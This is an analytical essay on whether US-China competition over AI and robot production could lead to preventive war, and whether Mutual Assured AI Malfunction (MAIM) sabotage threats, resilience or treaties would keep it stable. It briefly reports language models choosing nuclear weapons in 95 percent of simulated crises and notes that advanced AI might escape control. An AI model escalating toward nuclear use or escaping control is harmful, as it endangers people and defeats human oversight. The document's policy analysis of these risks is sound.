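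Nobody can measure A, B or c, and the two governments may not believe they are in the same game. In September 2026, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, as one would expect of someone who sees a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues also treat the countries as identical, which leaves out the possibility that one leads in AI and the other in factories.

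### Do nuclear weapons remove the motive?

In his paper for the RAND collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, Fearon argues that AGI won't let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. Fearon compares war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of destruction, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a more productive rival.

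Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country escape nuclear deterrence. A first strike on all of the enemy's weapons would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together, so even a very intelligent AI couldn't reliably predict that it would work. The other side could also disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or get around even a perfect missile defence by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai.

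This is a strong argument that an AI or production lead would not make conquest possible, and it weakens the case for a desperate attack. But Fearon's own 1995 theory shows why it isn't fully reassuring. A declining state may fight to avoid a bad peace, and a country with overwhelming industry could demand a lot without threatening to invade. Fearon answers that a nuclear power can resist such demands on vital matters by raising the risk of war. That leaves disputes that are important but not vital, and the two sides may disagree about which those are, most obviously in the case of Taiwan.

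Leaders might also wrongly believe that a first strike had become possible. Mueller thinks their expectations matter more for stability than the true state of the technology. Fearon doubts that improved odds would lead to a planned nuclear attack, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

Mueller's paper sets out three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects: protect them, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to the rival. These methods can conflict. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it stronger, and a country can't both harden its data centres and leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. Mueller also advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. This is good advice, but AI companies are unlikely to follow it because they want to impress investors. In *The AGI Rideout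 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. These measures would reduce the gains from an attack without threatening China much.

### War games

War games use human players instead of assuming, as models do, that governments calculate well. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, players work through a scenario called "Two Moonshots", which combines an immediate crisis for American security with a sign of where AI is heading. The exercises are meant to find out how the United States should prepare, so the results are better evidence of gaps in American planning than of what China would do.

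The roughly 25 tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* can't establish how likely a war is. If three of 25 games ended in war, the true rate under the same rules could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent, and the rules are guesses. The game's designers decide how fast AI improves and how much each side knows, which largely determines whether attacking looks sensible, and the players don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

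AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated international crises. The simulations were not about an AI race, and a model playing a part may behave differently from one advising a real president. Still, the results are a reason for caution about Kreps's hope that AI will guide leaders through a crisis.

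### The record of preventive war

Fear of decline has contributed to many wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon let it dominate the Balkans and threaten the survival of their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back once it was stronger. This fear made the Germans more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

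Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war because their prospects in peace looked so bad. An American embargo had cut off most of Japan's oil, so the Japanese navy would have grown weaker every month. This is the closest precedent for a country attacking because its rival controls a chokepoint, and it should worry anyone who wants to use chips or rare earths to force the other side to submit.

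Taylor's claim can make shifts in power look more dangerous than they are, because he started with wars and looked for their causes. Knowing how often a shift leads to war also requires counting the shifts that ended peacefully, as when Britain let the United States overtake it.

Nuclear-armed states have been more restrained than the theory might suggest. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal, but Truman and Eisenhower refused. The Kennedy administration asked Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme in 1963, and the Soviet Union considered attacking it in 1969, but neither attacked. In the 1980s Soviet leaders could see their country falling behind in technology and wealth, but they chose to retreat.

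These cases are encouraging but few, and none of the declining powers expected its rival to gain complete dominance within a year or two. Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in Kashmir in 1999.

Countries without nuclear weapons have had less protection. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The attackers expected retaliation they could bear. An American or Chinese leader could not expect the same after openly attacking the other country's AI industry, but might after a cyberattack that was hard to trace. Mueller considers such limited attacks much harder to deter than a major war, but they could still lead to one.

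## Would threats of sabotage keep the rivalry stable?

Threats of sabotage probably would not keep the rivalry stable by themselves. They could make governments more cautious about racing to superintelligence. But neither side could be sure when the other had gone too far, and an attack might only delay a project or start a larger conflict. Such threats would also do little against a lead in factories and robots.

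The debate began with *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name is modeled on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

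### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country with a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and destroy everyone, itself included. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so they expect those states to disable the project before it succeeds. Promises of restraint wouldn't help much because of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American assurances about peaceful use wouldn't reassure Russia.

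The threatened responses form an escalation ladder that starts with covert interference in the training of AI models and moves to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy to disrupt. Data centres for the most advanced models give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. Fixing these weaknesses would take years and slow down any country that tried.

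They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. It argues that a standoff of this kind is already forming, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable. They would need to have limited responses ready and tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage. The paper says they should also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival suspects a bid for dominance. Eventually they would let each other check where chips are and inspect data centres.

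### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective. They find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Threats to sabotage AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | A nuclear attack | No agreed level of AI progress |
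| Visible warning | Missiles in flight | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge |
| A known attacker | Usually obvious | AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace |
| Ability to hit back | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Unknown |
| An effective response | Almost certain devastation | Perhaps only a delay |
| Weapons that stay under control | Warheads don't launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape |
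| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments have adopted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as they do under MAD, so Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. A government may also hesitate to start a project that is likely to fail mysteriously, even if it would never learn who was responsible. They add that MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

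This answers some of the seven points, but the Iranian comparison is not reassuring, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Anonymous sabotage is also dangerous because a government may blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary breakdown for an attack.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. MAIM requires both sides to be able to launch one.

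### Seeing what the rival is doing

A government can't respond to a bid for dominance that it hasn't noticed. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough to track a rival's progress, which also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. A breakthrough might happen in any of several laboratories, and too suddenly for spies to report it in time. China would have to follow at least a dozen American developers. The United States would have less to uncover where Chinese companies publish their models, but their laboratories would be harder to infiltrate.

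Spying could make relations worse, because the victim can't tell whether a spy wants to monitor a project or steal it. A government that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced than it is.

A false alarm could lead to an unnecessary attack. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service.

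Even good intelligence would produce many such mistakes if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 10 of 200 large AI projects are real bids, and intelligence agencies correctly identify nine of them. If the agencies also wrongly flag one in ten of the other 190, they raise 19 false alarms. Only 9 of their 28 alarms, or about a third, are correct.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that under most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push governments to open their projects to inspection.

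*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a gap in their last point. MIRI has long warned about superintelligence and sympathizes with the aim of stopping it. But it points out that a government needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, and under MAIM it gets those inspections by threatening to punish a rival for crossing it. To avoid this circularity, a government might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI projects, which would look a lot like blackmail.

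### Where to draw the line

A country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that no single step seemed worth a war. This is already a problem for the line Hendrycks and Khoja propose, which is the full automation of AI research. AI is taking over that research at the leading companies bit by bit, so it would be hard to name the day it became fully automated.

MIRI adds that an intelligence recursion is about the last point when anyone could react. Drawing the line earlier is difficult too, because a model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be better at AI research. Developers also often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a model's abilities may keep improving after training as people find better ways to use it.

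In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. Governments could also clarify their limits through regular talks or, if necessary, small acts of sabotage. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives some support to the argument about vague threats, noting that a precise red line may encourage a rival to go right up to it.

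But a power grid is an easier case, because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout and whoever caused it would know the act was hostile. A company that automates a little more of its research every month may believe that it is just doing business.

MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in one place. Both are easier to observe than research. But this line would stop advanced AI development altogether and delay its benefits.

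### Would attacks stay limited?

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (March 2025), by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, made several of the main criticisms soon after the proposal appeared. According to Mazarr, the researchers doubted the threat was believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also expected each side to study the other's AI projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

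Lesser attacks might not slow a project enough. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of an AI project's computers, and the project's speed depended only on how many it had, a year's work would take about 13 and a half months. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued them.

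Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a state has little to lose by ignoring the threat, because the worst that sabotage can do is destroy the AI programme it would lose anyway by giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money and time protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, everyone else would at least know what it intended.

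That is a sensible defence of low-level pressure, but it does not explain why the pressure would stay low. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI by at least six months. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American AI seriously enough to cause the delay, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three produces his estimate. Lowering each number by ten points gives 15 percent, and raising each by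 ten gives 39 percent. The numbers are Delaney's own judgements, and he adds that even a successful standoff might not last.

### Why striking early may look attractive

A country that believes its rival is about to attack has a reason to attack first. Arnold fears that each side would know this about the other, which would increase the pressure on both to attack first.

Suppose leaders think a rival's dominance would be ten times as bad as the conflict they would risk by attacking. If they are sure an attack would work, it looks worthwhile whenever they see more than a 10 percent chance that the rival's project is a real bid for dominance. In the earlier example, about a third of alarms were correct, so these leaders would attack after every alarm and be wrong about two-thirds of the time. If an attack had only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold would rise to 20 percent, and they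 would still attack every time.

Whether threats of sabotage keep the rivalry stable therefore depends heavily on how leaders imagine superintelligence. In RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercises, Predd and colleagues found that players' beliefs about the advantage of reaching AGI first affected how seriously they considered responses that could destabilise relations with China.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments would feel the same pressure without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, like Russia, might start a war if it had no other way to stop a rival. An escalation ladder gives its leaders less drastic options to try first. This is the best argument for MAIM, and it is persuasive if governments are already planning attacks. Otherwise, a doctrine that treats attacks on data centres as normal could lead them to consider such attacks.

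### Sabotage against factories and robots

These arguments are about AI projects, so applying them to a lead in production takes some inference. Robots are a much harder target than data centres. A saboteur would have to reach about 20,000 machines to wreck 1 percent of the robots China had in 2024, and Chinese factories installed that many every three weeks in 2025.

Robots also spread gradually. China built up its lead over many years, and no single robot or factory made it dangerous. A government that tried to set a limit would be working from out-of-date counts, and it would have trouble explaining why two million robots were acceptable but three million justified an attack.

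Most factories serve civilian needs. An attack on plants that make cars, refrigerators or medicines would look like an attack on the whole country, and would probably kill workers. So it would be more likely to provoke a war than interfering with a training run would be, and it would achieve less. Withholding parts would be a more plausible way to slow the rival's production, at least for a while.

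Sabotage might work if the factories couldn't run without AI in a few large data centres. An American-led industrial explosion could start this way, with superintelligent AI directing the work. A Chinese lead that relied on existing factories and ordinary AI running on local computers would be much harder to stop.

MAIM would then protect China better than the United States, because China could threaten the data centres behind an American lead, while the United States would have no similar way to threaten the factories behind a Chinese one. American leaders would have little reason to leave their data centres exposed to sabotage unless they cared more about preventing superintelligence than about the balance of production.

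They might not need a comparable threat, though. In the RAND collection, Fearon suggests that AGI's main military benefit may go to whoever uses it to make their arms industry far more efficient than anyone else's. But his argument about nuclear deterrence applies to that advantage too.

### Resilience

In RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient, to make attacks on it pointless. They aim to keep the country's options open rather than to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy would protect AI projects, whereas MAIM depends on those projects staying vulnerable.

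The protection could include stronger defences, hidden or duplicated facilities and the ability to rebuild quickly. Mueller warns that a country has to spend most of the money, and accept most of the slowdown in AI progress, in advance. It also has to protect almost everything, since an attacker can choose the weakest point. Private companies own most of the American AI industry and may resist paying for spare capacity that they hope never to use.

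Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. He admits that the promise would be weak on its own because the two governments don't trust each other. RAND adds that if serious AI accidents become common, being good at handling them could become a competitive advantage.

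Resilience protects a country from attack but doesn't stop its rival from pulling ahead. Mazarr isn't very worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give either side complete control. He may be too confident, since AI has so far progressed only a little more slowly than in the scenario *AI 2027*, where even a two-month lead matters enormously.

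### Negotiated limits

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think a treaty limiting AI itself is almost impossible to verify. An inspector can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the host country's tanks and aircraft, but one who examined an advanced AI model might learn about its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. Civilian and military AI are also so similar that a government could easily pass one off as the other.

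They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members could require it to run on special hardware or separate networks, or to carry a digital mark that inspectors can check. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the same rules.

Policy can create such differences. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could easily tell the two apart.

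Companies might join to avoid losing customers. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

Vaynman and Volpe concede that the cartel would fail if secretly getting ahead brought a large and lasting advantage. They assume that the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. So the cartel might work for ordinary military AI, but it would fail in the situation MAIM addresses. Competing governments would also have to agree on the rules, and the American-Chinese dialogue that began in September 2026 has not produced any.

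Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to reach an agreement, because governments would accept inspections more readily if refusing them meant risking sabotage. The threat might also help enforce the agreement afterwards, but both sides would still need a way to detect cheating.

Robots are also hard to classify as military or civilian, because the same robot arm can weld both buses and armoured vehicles. Finished weapons are much easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe's argument implies that a limit on missiles or warships would be more practical than a limit on robots, although a country could still build factories and later convert them to make weapons.

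### Sharing the gains

The leading country could also make its success less frightening. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that China's progress gives the United States a reason to collaborate with it. Mueller's examples of reassurance include joint AI development, technology exchanges between companies, and enough openness to calm fears of American domination.

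The leader might not have to give up much. In the worked example of preventive war, the trailing country attacked because it expected to keep only 10 percent of the disputed stake later. If it could count on keeping 28 percent, peace would be worth as much to it as war (1 + 5 × 0.28 = 2.4).

The offer would be hard to make binding. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. But a country with a decisive advantage could stop providing them, and nobody could make it resume. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself. China would also need some way to check that the AI actually had the rule.

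A robot factory on the trailing country's soil would be harder for the leader to take back than an AI service, because it would keep running without the leader's help, at least until it needed parts. The factory would therefore do more to reassure the trailing country. It would also do more to strengthen that country, so a leading government that wanted to stay ahead might refuse to offer it.
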